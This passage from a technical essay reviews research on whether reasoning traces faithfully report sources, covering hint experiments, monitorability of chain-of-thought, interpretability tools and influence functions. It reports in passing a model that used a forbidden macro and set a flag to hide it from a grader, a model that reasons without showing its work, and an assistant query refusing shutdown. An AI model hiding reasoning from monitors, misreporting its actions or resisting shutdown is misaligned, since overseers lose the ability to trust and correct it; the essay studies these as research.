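Cornish and Rogers reply that a model that ignores a correct note has still made a choice, which a faithful trace would report. That seems too strict for a question about credit, since people don't cite notes they ignored. Their better evidence is that the correct note changed how the model worked. The model rechecked its reasoning in 45.2 percent of these answers, compared with 62.3 percent without a hint. Losing that check is harmless on an easy puzzle, but in research, knowing in advance which way the answer goes can save a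 great deal of searching, as it did when a small hint allowed GPT-5.5 to disprove the unit-distance conjecture.

Most experiments set aside cases where the answer doesn't change. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek et al., 2025) examined cases where a model kept its correct answer despite a misleading hint. These made up 67 to 76 percent of the total, and many models failed to mention the hint in these cases too.

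Redwood's experiment tests correct hints properly because it uses only questions that the model had got wrong without a hint. All thirty models disclosed correct hints less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Redwood then reran the questions without hints and dropped the roughly 41 percent that a model sometimes got right. The gap shrank to 19 points but remained for every model. A gap of about 21 points also remained when any mention of the hint counted as disclosure.

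The gap is the most relevant result here for questions about intellectual sources. A wrong hint produces a contradiction that the model often works through in its trace, but the model can use a correct hint without mentioning it because the hint fits the rest of the reasoning.

### The newest models

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* finds that all the Claude models tested still followed hints, although the newer ones followed wrong hints less often than the older ones. Anthropic, however, had stopped relying on hint tests by the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the grounds that its newer models rarely used the hints. Claude Fable 5 followed wrong hints more than any other Claude model tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also followed wrong hints often and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly open about using hints.

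But outsiders see only rewritten versions of the traces from GPT, Gemini and the latest Claude models. If a GPT-5.6 summary leaves out a hint, either the model or the summariser may have dropped it. The low rate still describes what the public would see, which is often what matters in practice, but it can't be compared directly with rates from original traces.

Developers can read the original traces, and their reports give mixed results on faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed these reports up to October 2026. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra suggested that the model's traces were less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios. Anthropic's audits kept finding unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in the company's more powerful models. No leading developer published a full set of faithfulness tests.

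Training can make traces more likely to disclose their sources. *CRoS* (2026) describes a method that rewards traces for their causal connection to the answer. In one example, a number-sequence problem, a wrong hint led seven versions of a model to change their answer from 1, which was correct, to 0. Most of them invented a pattern that led to 0. The version trained with CRoS wrote that "The next number should be 0 to match the provided answer." In another example, a model trained with a rival method multiplied 15 by 0.25 by 0.0625 and reported the hinted value, 0.24609375, instead of the correct product, 0.234375. A reader who checked the multiplication would find the error but have no reason to suspect that it came from a hint.

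### The trace and the final answer

Final answers disclose much less than traces do. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the trace and the final answer for words associated with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4 percent of cases, only in the trace in 55.4 percent, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. In the most extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, the words appeared in 93 percent of traces and in none of the 819 final answers.

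The exact figures may be unreliable, and the 55.4 percent is probably too high, because the search words include "consistent", "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which are common in ordinary reasoning. A trace of several thousand words is more likely to contain them than a short answer is. Even so, a bad word list alone is unlikely to explain GPT-OSS-120B's result.

For the unit-distance proof, the model's final response is verbatim, but a final response is where a model is least likely to mention what influenced it. So the absence of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's names from that response is weak evidence that the model didn't think of them while working.

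### Why a trace might omit a source

An omission needn't involve concealment. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the statements in a trace generally help the model reach an answer. Naming a hint, like naming the author of a lemma, may not help, and then there is little reason for the trace to include it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a related objection to the hint experiment. They argue that a trace compresses a large computation into a short text, so a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They had three small models answer each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance reached nearly 90 percent with one model and stayed below 50 percent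 with the other two. For hints in metadata or black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. I don't think it supports that conclusion, because any event that happens occasionally is more likely to happen at least once in 16 attempts than in one. A model that mentioned the professor in 13 percent of its traces would do so at least once in 16 independent attempts about 89 percent of the time. For someone reading one published trace, the single-attempt rate still applies. The result does give an auditor who can rerun the model a reason to do so many times and search all the traces, since a name missing from one may appear in another.

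### Sources cited but not used

The opposite error is citing something the model didn't rely on. This happens easily in systems that retrieve documents and attach them to their answers. Wallat and colleagues distinguish a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model relied on the document. A system can produce an answer from its weights, find a page that agrees with it, and cite that page. Most citation checks would pass this citation because they only compare the statement with the page.

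Suppose a model with web access writes down Brandt's lemma from its weights, then retrieves a 1995 textbook that repeats the lemma and cites the textbook. The citation is accurate and lets a reader verify the lemma, but it is no evidence of where the model got it, and it credits an author who was also repeating Brandt. This is a realistic concern for reasoning models in particular, because *Lost-in-the-Later* found that they made less use of supplied text than other models did.

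An auditor can test for this by reversing the hint experiment, deleting the textbook page from the context and running the model again. If the lemma still appears in nearly every run, the answer didn't depend on the page. If it disappears, the citation was probably faithful. In a stronger version, the auditor edits the page, for instance by slightly changing a constant in the lemma, and checks whether the new constant appears in the answer. Both tests need repeated runs, for the same reason that METR's 16 spontaneous corrections were a problem.

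Judges in the hint experiments have to guard against the same error. Redwood instructed the judge to reject a trace that reached its answer independently and mentioned the hint only as a final check. But the judge had only the text, and a model that relied on the hint from the start could also write that it used the hint only as a final check.

### Faithful traces and monitorable traces

Safety researchers often need a trace only to be monitorable, which is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A trace is monitorable if a reader can detect the behaviour they are looking for, even if it doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer. For example, if a model plans to sabotage a program, the trace only has to include enough of the plan for a monitor to recognise it.

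On this basis, METR argues that the low disclosure rates are less alarming than they look. Its researchers gave three models math problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, along with hints that ranged from a bare answer to a small puzzle. One hint was a software log in which the answer was the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers also prompted the models to use the hints, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

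In 21,272 runs, the hint was too complex for the model to decode without writing out its reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the trace might have hidden the decoding steps and not mentioned the hint. METR also gave the traces to another model, o3, without indicating whether there had been a hint. o3 correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs that used a hint and 96.2 percent of those that didn't.

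That is a strong result about detecting complex reasoning, and it agrees with the finding that models need their traces for hard problems. It is much less useful for identifying sources, because METR's relaxed standard accepts a trace that shows the main steps from the hint to the answer, even if the trace misreports where they came from. In one of METR's illustrations, a model claims to have seen the calculation in a dream, and the trace passes because it includes the calculation. This standard is reasonable for a monitor, but it allows the failure that the hint's writer would complain about, a false account of the source. When METR applied the stricter standard, which requires an acknowledgement of the hint, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex hints.

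The detector's task was also easier than auditing mathematics would be. Counting the letters in a Latin phrase looks nothing like solving a competition problem, but a proof that uses a lemma from Brandt's note can look just like one in which the model found the lemma itself. An error rate that is tolerable for initial screening may also be too high for an accusation. If the model had used no hidden source for any of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, a detector with a 3.8 percent false-positive rate would still flag about 14 of them.

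Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer a different defence of what models write about their own reasoning. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no judgements and explain them, for example whether a patient had heart disease. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

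(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, and the result held when the predictor read reasoning traces instead of explanations. A model's own explanation helped the predictor more than one written by another model that had given the same answer. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictor models got the next case wrong.

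So explanations contain information about which features of a case a model responds to. But those features were all in the prompt, and the test didn't examine where the model had learned that chest pain matters. A comparable test for sources would measure whether a trace that credits Brandt's note helps someone predict what the model does when the note is removed. That experiment is feasible for a note in the context.

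### From planted hints to training sources

The experiments don't support applying their disclosure rates, whether a quarter or three quarters, to training data. In the experiments, the researcher can run the same model with and without the hint, and so knows when the hint changed the answer. Nobody can remove Brandt's note from a finished model's training data by editing the prompt. Without knowing which answers a training source influenced, a researcher can't calculate how often the model discloses that influence.

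The rates are plausibly an upper limit on how often models would mention an obscure source from training, such as Brandt's note. If models often fail to mention a professor whose opinion is a few lines above, they should be even less likely to mention a paper they last encountered in training. This reasoning is less convincing for famous results, because mathematicians habitually call them by their discoverers' names. The unit-distance model wrote "Golod-Shafarevich", perhaps because that is what the argument is called. Planted hints have no customary name, and some of them gave the model a reason not to mention them.

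The finding that a source's absence from a trace is weak evidence does carry over. Models leave out influences that are in the prompt, especially when the influence is correct and fits the rest of the argument, as a useful lemma would. An author whose name is missing from a trace therefore learns very little about whether the model used her work. If her name does appear, she can check whether the cited work exists and contains the idea, but this doesn't establish that the model got the idea there. In the hint experiments, the prompt mentioned the professor, so the model only had to repeat what was there. A model that names Brandt without having her note in its context must have some other basis for connecting her with the lemma.

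## Whether a model can know where it learned something

Unless a model is guessing, its basis for naming a source has to be in its weights, and ordinary training doesn't store a record there of where each thing was learned. A model can learn Brandt's name along with her lemma only if some training text mentioned them together.

### What a training step leaves behind

At each step of pretraining, a program takes a batch of passages and calculates the model's loss on each one, a number that is high when the model gave the real next words a low probability. In its simplest form, the program then updates the weights θ by the rule

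θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B.

Here g₁ is the gradient for the first passage, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. B is the number of passages, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

If Brandt's note is the first passage, it affects the weights only through g₁. The program adds g₁ to the other gradients, and nobody can recover the terms of a sum from the total alone.

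In this calculation, a title or an author's name is only more words to predict. If a web crawler kept the body of Brandt's note but dropped the heading, the model could learn the lemma without anything that connects it to her. It could also learn her name from a textbook that calls the result "Brandt's lemma", without training on the note at all.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) may be one partial exception. It reports that a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, encode how recently in training it encountered something. This gives only a rough date, which many other documents would share.

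### Recalled names and invented citations

A model can also write a citation without recalling a source. It has learned what references look like, so it can predict a plausible author, journal and year for a lemma about networks. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fabrication rates of 86 percent and up to 91.4 percent in references that older models wrote unaided.

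Looking up a reference exposes a fabrication, but it doesn't expose a lucky guess. Wikipedia makes guessing easy, because an article's title is usually the name of its subject. A model that answers a question about Marie Curie can cite "Marie Curie" without remembering any article. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to cite sources from memory, 23 percent of its citations were right on a set of Wikipedia questions. On questions about scientific papers none were, although its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy. The model had the content of the papers, or of texts like them, and could not name one. (It had to produce each title exactly, which makes the zero look somewhat worse than it is.)

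### Training a model to cite its training data

Developers could try to train a model to connect facts to the documents it learned them from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people, put each fact in only one document, and labelled each document with pieces of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on all the documents, then used examples based on half of them to teach it to answer a question and give the label of the supporting document. They tested it with questions based on the other half.

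Placing a label once at the end of each document worked badly because the model learned to connect the label with the whole document, while each question concerns a single fact. Repeating the label after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly, and its first choice of label was right for 47.3 percent of those answers, so it got both the answer and the source right about 42 percent of the time. With random eight-digit labels, its first choice was right for only 39.8 percent of correct answers.

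Repetition added about 80 percent more training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing time. Khalifa and colleagues also had to prevent the model from drawing on one document while processing another in the same sequence, because otherwise it attached labels to facts from neighbouring documents.

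Huang and colleagues moved to real documents and used their titles as labels. Their method, Active Indexing, uses other models to write synthetic questions and answers about the documents. Some questions name a document and ask about its contents. Others ask for facts from several documents, and their answers cite the titles. The table shows the percentage of correct citations for a 7-billion-parameter model and for GPT-4.1 without this training.

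| Source of the questions | No labels | Title after each passage | Active Indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | not tested |

Adding titles helped little, even with more repetition. In a further test on the invented documents, a model trained many times on the titled passages could name a document from its full text 74.6 percent of the time. When it started from its own answer to a question, it named the right document only 6.0 percent of the time. Active Indexing raised that to 54.2 percent. The second task is the relevant one for Brandt, because an auditor starts with the model's proof and looks for the note.

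#### Whether the cited document is the origin

These scores measure whether a document supports the answer, or whether the question was written from it. Neither shows that the model learned the answer there. On the scientific papers, answer accuracy was 65.9 without the extra training and 66.6 with Active Indexing, while correct citations rose from 0.6 to 32.6 percent. Most likely, the model could already answer many of these questions and learned afterwards which paper to cite. It might similarly have learned Brandt's lemma from a textbook and the title of her paper from the indexing. The citation would then correctly credit Brandt but be wrong as a record of where the model learned the lemma.

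The invented documents are a better test of origin, since the model could hardly have learned their contents anywhere else. On these documents, about three-quarters of the citations were wrong.

Both methods also restrict the model to a fixed list of labels, which keeps it from inventing sources but forces it to pick a label even when the real source isn't listed. A private conversation with a chatbot, like the ones Thom asked OpenAI about, would not appear unless the developer had labelled it.

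Active Indexing also requires much more training text. It turned 390 million tokens of documents into 2.75 billion tokens of synthetic text, about seven times as many. At that ratio, the 10 trillion tokens behind GPT-6 Astra would need some 70 trillion more. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, and a developer could reasonably start with published mathematics. But the experiments tested facts, such as where an invented person went to university. A proof technique that appears in different forms in forty papers is much harder to tie to one label.

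### Marking steps as retrieved or inferred

A less ambitious approach is to have the model mark which steps in its trace came from the context and which from its weights. In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to do this using a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as linked triples. For example, one triple connects the American League West to the Seattle Mariners, and another connects the Mariners to their mascot, the Mariner Moose. A larger model received each training question with its correct answer and some possibly useful chains of triples. It wrote out the reasoning and tagged each step as KG (from the graph) or INFERRED (from the model's own knowledge), and the smaller model learned to imitate this tagged reasoning.

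With access to the graph, the trained model's first answer was right for 87.1 percent of questions in one set and 65.6 percent in a harder one. Without the tags, the figures were 88.1 and 68.1 percent. The tags therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, but accurate answers are not evidence that the tags are correct. Human reviewers judged 86 and 83 percent of sampled training traces to be logically sound and factually correct, but they did not check where each step came from.

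The tags also come from a model that could not inspect the smaller model's weights and could only compare each step with the supplied chains. As with the classification in *Lost-in-the-Later*, a KG tag can be wrong about the cause if the fact was also in the weights. An INFERRED tag names no source, so Brandt would learn nothing from one on a lemma that the model produced without web access.

Another design stores facts outside the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes small models, with up to 382 million weights, that learn during pretraining to look facts up in a database of 54.6 million triples taken from their Wikipedia training text. A lookup can leave a record, so a fact that would have come from a training source comes from an in-context source instead. This works better for simple facts, such as birthdays, than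 for ideas, such as replacing the Gaussian integers with larger number fields.

### What models can report about their training

Models can describe some effects of their training that no training text described. For *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, but never named it. The models could then describe themselves as inclined to take risks. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data can, and that their predictions adapt when the behaviour changes. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced introspection adapters, a technique for training a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning.

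A model could have useful self-knowledge about its behaviour without retaining anything about the examples that produced that behaviour. It might correctly report that it tends to try number fields on geometry problems, and an auditor could check this by giving it fifty geometry problems. If the model also reported that it got the habit from a particular paper, the auditor could not confirm that by giving it more problems.

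In subliminal learning, the training text seems to contain nothing that the model could report as the source of what it learned. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A teacher model, prompted to be obsessed with a subject such as cats, continued sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". A student model fine-tuned on these numbers sometimes acquired the obsession and gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller open model.

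The student can report that it likes cats, but it can't correctly trace this preference to a text about cats, because its fine-tuning data contained none. Someone who searched that data for cats would find nothing. The same could happen with synthetic data, if an older model's leaning towards certain methods passed to a newer one through text that never mentions them. That is speculative, since a preference is far simpler than a lemma. The effect may also be limited to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, according to the title of the 2026 paper.

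### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's computation instead of asking the model about it. Circuit tracing estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel routes, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is how people explain addition in the texts it trained on. A model asked where it got a lemma could likewise name the source that textbooks usually cite.

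Tracing can help show whether a model relied on its context. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The tracing indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, then relied more on that figure than on the tool's result. The same kind of analysis might show whether a model used a retrieved page or a lemma it had already produced.

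#### Translating activations into text

The natural language autoencoder itself turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation h, and a second copy tries to reconstruct h from the description alone. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Training therefore rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions ĥ. The measure of success is

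1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have some connection to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the end of the first line of a couplet, they indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words to match, converted the edited description back into an activation, and used the difference to steer the model, which switched to the new rhyme about half the time. The tool can also reveal things that a model doesn't write down. In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro against its instructions and set a flag to indicate that it hadn't. The descriptions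 referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

The tool is least reliable about the details that matter for attribution. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were also more often right. So a description that mentions network theory would deserve more trust than one that names Ilse Brandt.

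Another tool, the J++ lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they call the work preliminary.

Anthropic increasingly needs such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in its trace. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating activations into text in its production systems, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

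Even a perfect translation of a model's activations would show only what the model represents. Suppose it revealed Brandt's name in the activations while the model wrote out her lemma without crediting her. That would expose an omission in the trace, and Brandt would have good reason to ask for a citation. But the model could have learned to connect her with the lemma from her note, a textbook or a forum post, and the activations might look the same in each case.

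An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on Russian as the user's first language before the prompt gave any plausible cue, but they did not show what in training had caused this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. In a separate test, AI agents equipped with the tool could sometimes identify the cause of a model's misbehaviour without seeing its training data, but the experimenters had caused that misbehaviour deliberately and so could check the agents' answers.

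## How influence functions trace an output to training data

Anthropic's researchers confirmed their explanation of the Russian answer by searching the training data for the kind of example they suspected. Training-data attribution estimates how an output would change if the developer had left a particular document out of training, and it can be used without first suspecting a particular kind of example.

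The direct test of a document's influence on an output is to delete the document, retrain the model and compare the outputs. But testing a million documents one by one would take a million training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to estimate the result from one trained model with the influence function, a technique from statistics.

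### The formula

Let θ stand for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for its loss on a document z. There are n training documents, and we assume that training found the weights that minimise the mean loss

J(θ) = (L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(z_n, θ)) / n.

Now give one document z slightly more weight by adding ε L(z, θ), where ε is a small number. The best weights move a little, to θ(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

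∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + g_z = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_z.

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z at the trained weights, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian H. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of J, and it describes how quickly the gradient of the mean loss changes as the weights move.

The output under investigation is the query, q. It could be the passage of a proof that states Brandt's lemma, together with the prompt. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that passage. If g_q is the gradient of this loss, the chain rule gives

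dL(q)/dε = −g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Each document starts with a weight of 1/n in the mean, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The minus signs cancel:

change in query loss ≈ (1/n) g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

The product g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z is the influence score, although some papers keep the minus sign. With the sign used here, a positive score means that removing the document would make the output less probable, and a negative score means that removing it would make the output more probable.

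### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights and was trained on 1,000 documents. H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a gradient by H⁻¹ divides its first component by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The query gradient is (1, 3).

| Document | Gradient | Dot product with query gradient | Influence score | Rise in query loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
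| A | (2, 1) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2/4 + 3 = 3.5 | 0.0035 |
| B | (6, 0) | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6/4 + 0 = 1.5 | 0.0015 |

Document B ranks first on the raw dot product, but A has the higher influence score. B's gradient lies entirely in the first direction, where the mean loss curves four times as sharply. If B were removed, the first weight would barely move because the other 999 documents constrain it. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

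They illustrate the difference with a simple model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. If H⁻¹ is left out, every training image of a seven appears to help the model recognise a new seven. Including it shows that many of those images make recognition worse, because the model treats them as very different from the new one.

The effect is small even for A. A 0.0035 rise in the loss lowers the output's probability by about 0.35 percent, for instance from 10 percent to 9.965 percent.

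We can estimate the effect of removing several documents by adding their scores. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that this can be inaccurate for a large group, since the formula assumes a small change in the weights. The estimate is likely to be inaccurate for Brandt's note and the forty textbooks that repeat her lemma. Each text would have a score near zero, so the 41 scores could add up to very little even though removing all the texts would have a large effect.

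### Why large models are difficult

For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 quintillion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by using an iterative method to approximate H⁻¹g_q once for each query. They then take the dot product of the result with each document's gradient. This is still slow for large language models, because the method can need thousands of iterations, each of which takes at least as much computation as calculating a gradient.

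The documents' gradients also require a lot of computation and storage. Calculating all of them costs about as much as one pass through the training data, which is often more than $1 million according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). Each gradient of an 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes. Storing one for each of the 365 million passages in C4, a public collection of web text, would take about 5.8 exabytes, or 5.8 million terabytes.

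The derivation also assumes that training reached a unique minimum. Developers normally stop training before a minimum, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, in which case H may have no inverse. Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix (an approximation to H that never has negative curvature), I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number called the damping.

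The choice of damping can affect which training example gets the most credit. In the worked example, treating H as G and setting λ to 1 lowers A's score from 3.5 to 1.9 and B's from 1.5 to 1.2. When λ is above 8, B scores higher than A.

This replacement also changes what the score estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that the score approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one document better or worse, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or moving its weights far. This is narrower than estimating what the model would have been like if Brandt's note had never been in its data. If the note had helped the model develop a new way of representing networks early in training, the score would probably not reflect that.

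### Approximating the Hessian

Grosse and colleagues extended influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights by using EK-FAC, an approximation to G. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and builds that layer's part of G from two much smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have a million each. The Kronecker product of the small matrices is a large matrix that can be inverted by inverting only the small ones. EK-FAC then measures the curvature along each of the product's eigenvectors and uses these measurements in place of its eigenvalues.

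Researchers need to fit EK-FAC only once for each model, but they still need to compute the documents' gradients. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. In the first, they calculated gradients only for the 10,000 passages whose distinctive words overlapped most with the query's. This can exclude a document that expresses the same idea in different words. In the second, they compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, and compared each document's gradient with all of them at once.

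Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also considered only the weights in the multilayer perceptrons, which hold most of the network's weights.

One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little or no connection to it in meaning.

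A passage had a significant influence score only if its phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the output. So a textbook that states the conclusion of Brandt's lemma before its conditions might score low for a proof that states the conditions first.

### Compressing the gradients

A document's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so with enough storage researchers can calculate it once and reuse it. To make it small enough to keep, they multiply it by a projection matrix P, which turns billions of numbers into a few thousand. A random P approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. The score becomes

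(P g_q)ᵀ (P H Pᵀ)⁻¹ (P g_z).

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea by replacing the model with a linear approximation near its final weights and projecting the gradients. It scores each document with a standard formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. It then averages the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data and shrinks them all towards zero, so the smallest become zero.

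TRAK averages across training runs because two runs on the same data can produce different models, and no document can explain that difference. Its scores therefore reflect what the training procedure tends to produce, while a dispute over one proof concerns the particular model that wrote it. TRAK can also use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during a single run.

LoGra, a method by Choe and colleagues, needs only the final model. Projecting the gradients of an 8-billion-weight model to about 4,000 numbers would ordinarily require a 128-terabyte matrix. LoGra compresses each layer's inputs and output gradients before combining them, which reduces the projection matrices to about 1 gigabyte.

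Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Meta's Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of web text. The compressed gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. EK-FAC stored only 89 gigabytes but had to recalculate the documents' gradients for each batch of queries, which would have taken 11,300 hours on one graphics processor for 256 queries. At LoGra's rate, the 10 trillion tokens used to train GPT-6 Astra would need about 35 petabytes. A company that trains such models could probably afford that much storage.

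Choe and colleagues did not have Llama's training data, so they used a public collection and assumed that Llama had trained on most of it. The formula can be used to score any document, whether or not the model trained on it. If Brandt's note has a high score, training on it would have made the lemma more probable, but showing that the model did train on it requires other evidence.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) had the training data for their 8-billion-parameter model because they had trained it themselves on C4. Their method, TrackStar, searched all 365 million passages. It divides each component of a gradient by its typical size and projects the result down to 65,536 numbers. It also reduces the components that many queries share, because otherwise passages that only resemble the question's format tend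 to rank highly.

TrackStar then scales each corrected gradient to length 1, so that odd passages with very large gradients don't rank first for every query. In the two-weight example, this would change the scores from 3.5 and 1.5 to 0.81 and 0.16. A still ranks first, but the scores now measure similarity and no longer estimate a change in the loss.

Many of the passages that TrackStar ranks highly state the fact in question. Others only reinforce general patterns, such as which names are common. An author could therefore appear near the top of the list without having written anything about the fact.

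Storage needs are still falling. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, keep little more than the sign of each number in a projected gradient. Their method stores less than 16 kilobytes per example on models with up to 32 billion weights. At that size, gradients for all of C4 would fit in about 6 terabytes.

The signal from a training document can be weak even before compression. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model assigns probability p to a token, the token's gradient under the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − p. An alternative loss, the negative log-odds, removes this factor. Suppose the model has learned Brandt's lemma so well that it predicts the key words of her note with probability 0.99. Under the usual loss, their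 gradients are a hundredth of the size they would be under the alternative. Averaging over a long document dilutes them further. Yu and colleagues recommend using the alternative loss and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens.

### Following the training run

A document can also have effects that depend on when the model trained on it. Unrolled differentiation estimates them by following the steps of the training run. Suppose one step, with step size η, used Brandt's note in a batch of B passages. If the developer had dropped the note from that batch, the weights after the step would have differed by

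δ = η g_z / B,

where g_z is the note's gradient at that moment. Later steps carry the difference forward, each one changing it to approximately

δ(new) = (I − ηH) δ(old).

With H from the worked example and η = 0.1, each step preserves 60 percent of the difference in the first weight and 90 percent of the difference in the second. After ten steps, less than 1 percent of the first difference and about 35 percent of the second remain. The dot product of g_q with the difference remaining at the end of training estimates the change in the query loss.

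This approach does not assume that training reached a minimum. Its main drawback is that it needs the model's state at every step. SOURCE, a method introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), needs only a few checkpoints. It divides the training run into segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature are stable within each one (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025). It can still account for the step-size schedule and when the model trained on a document.

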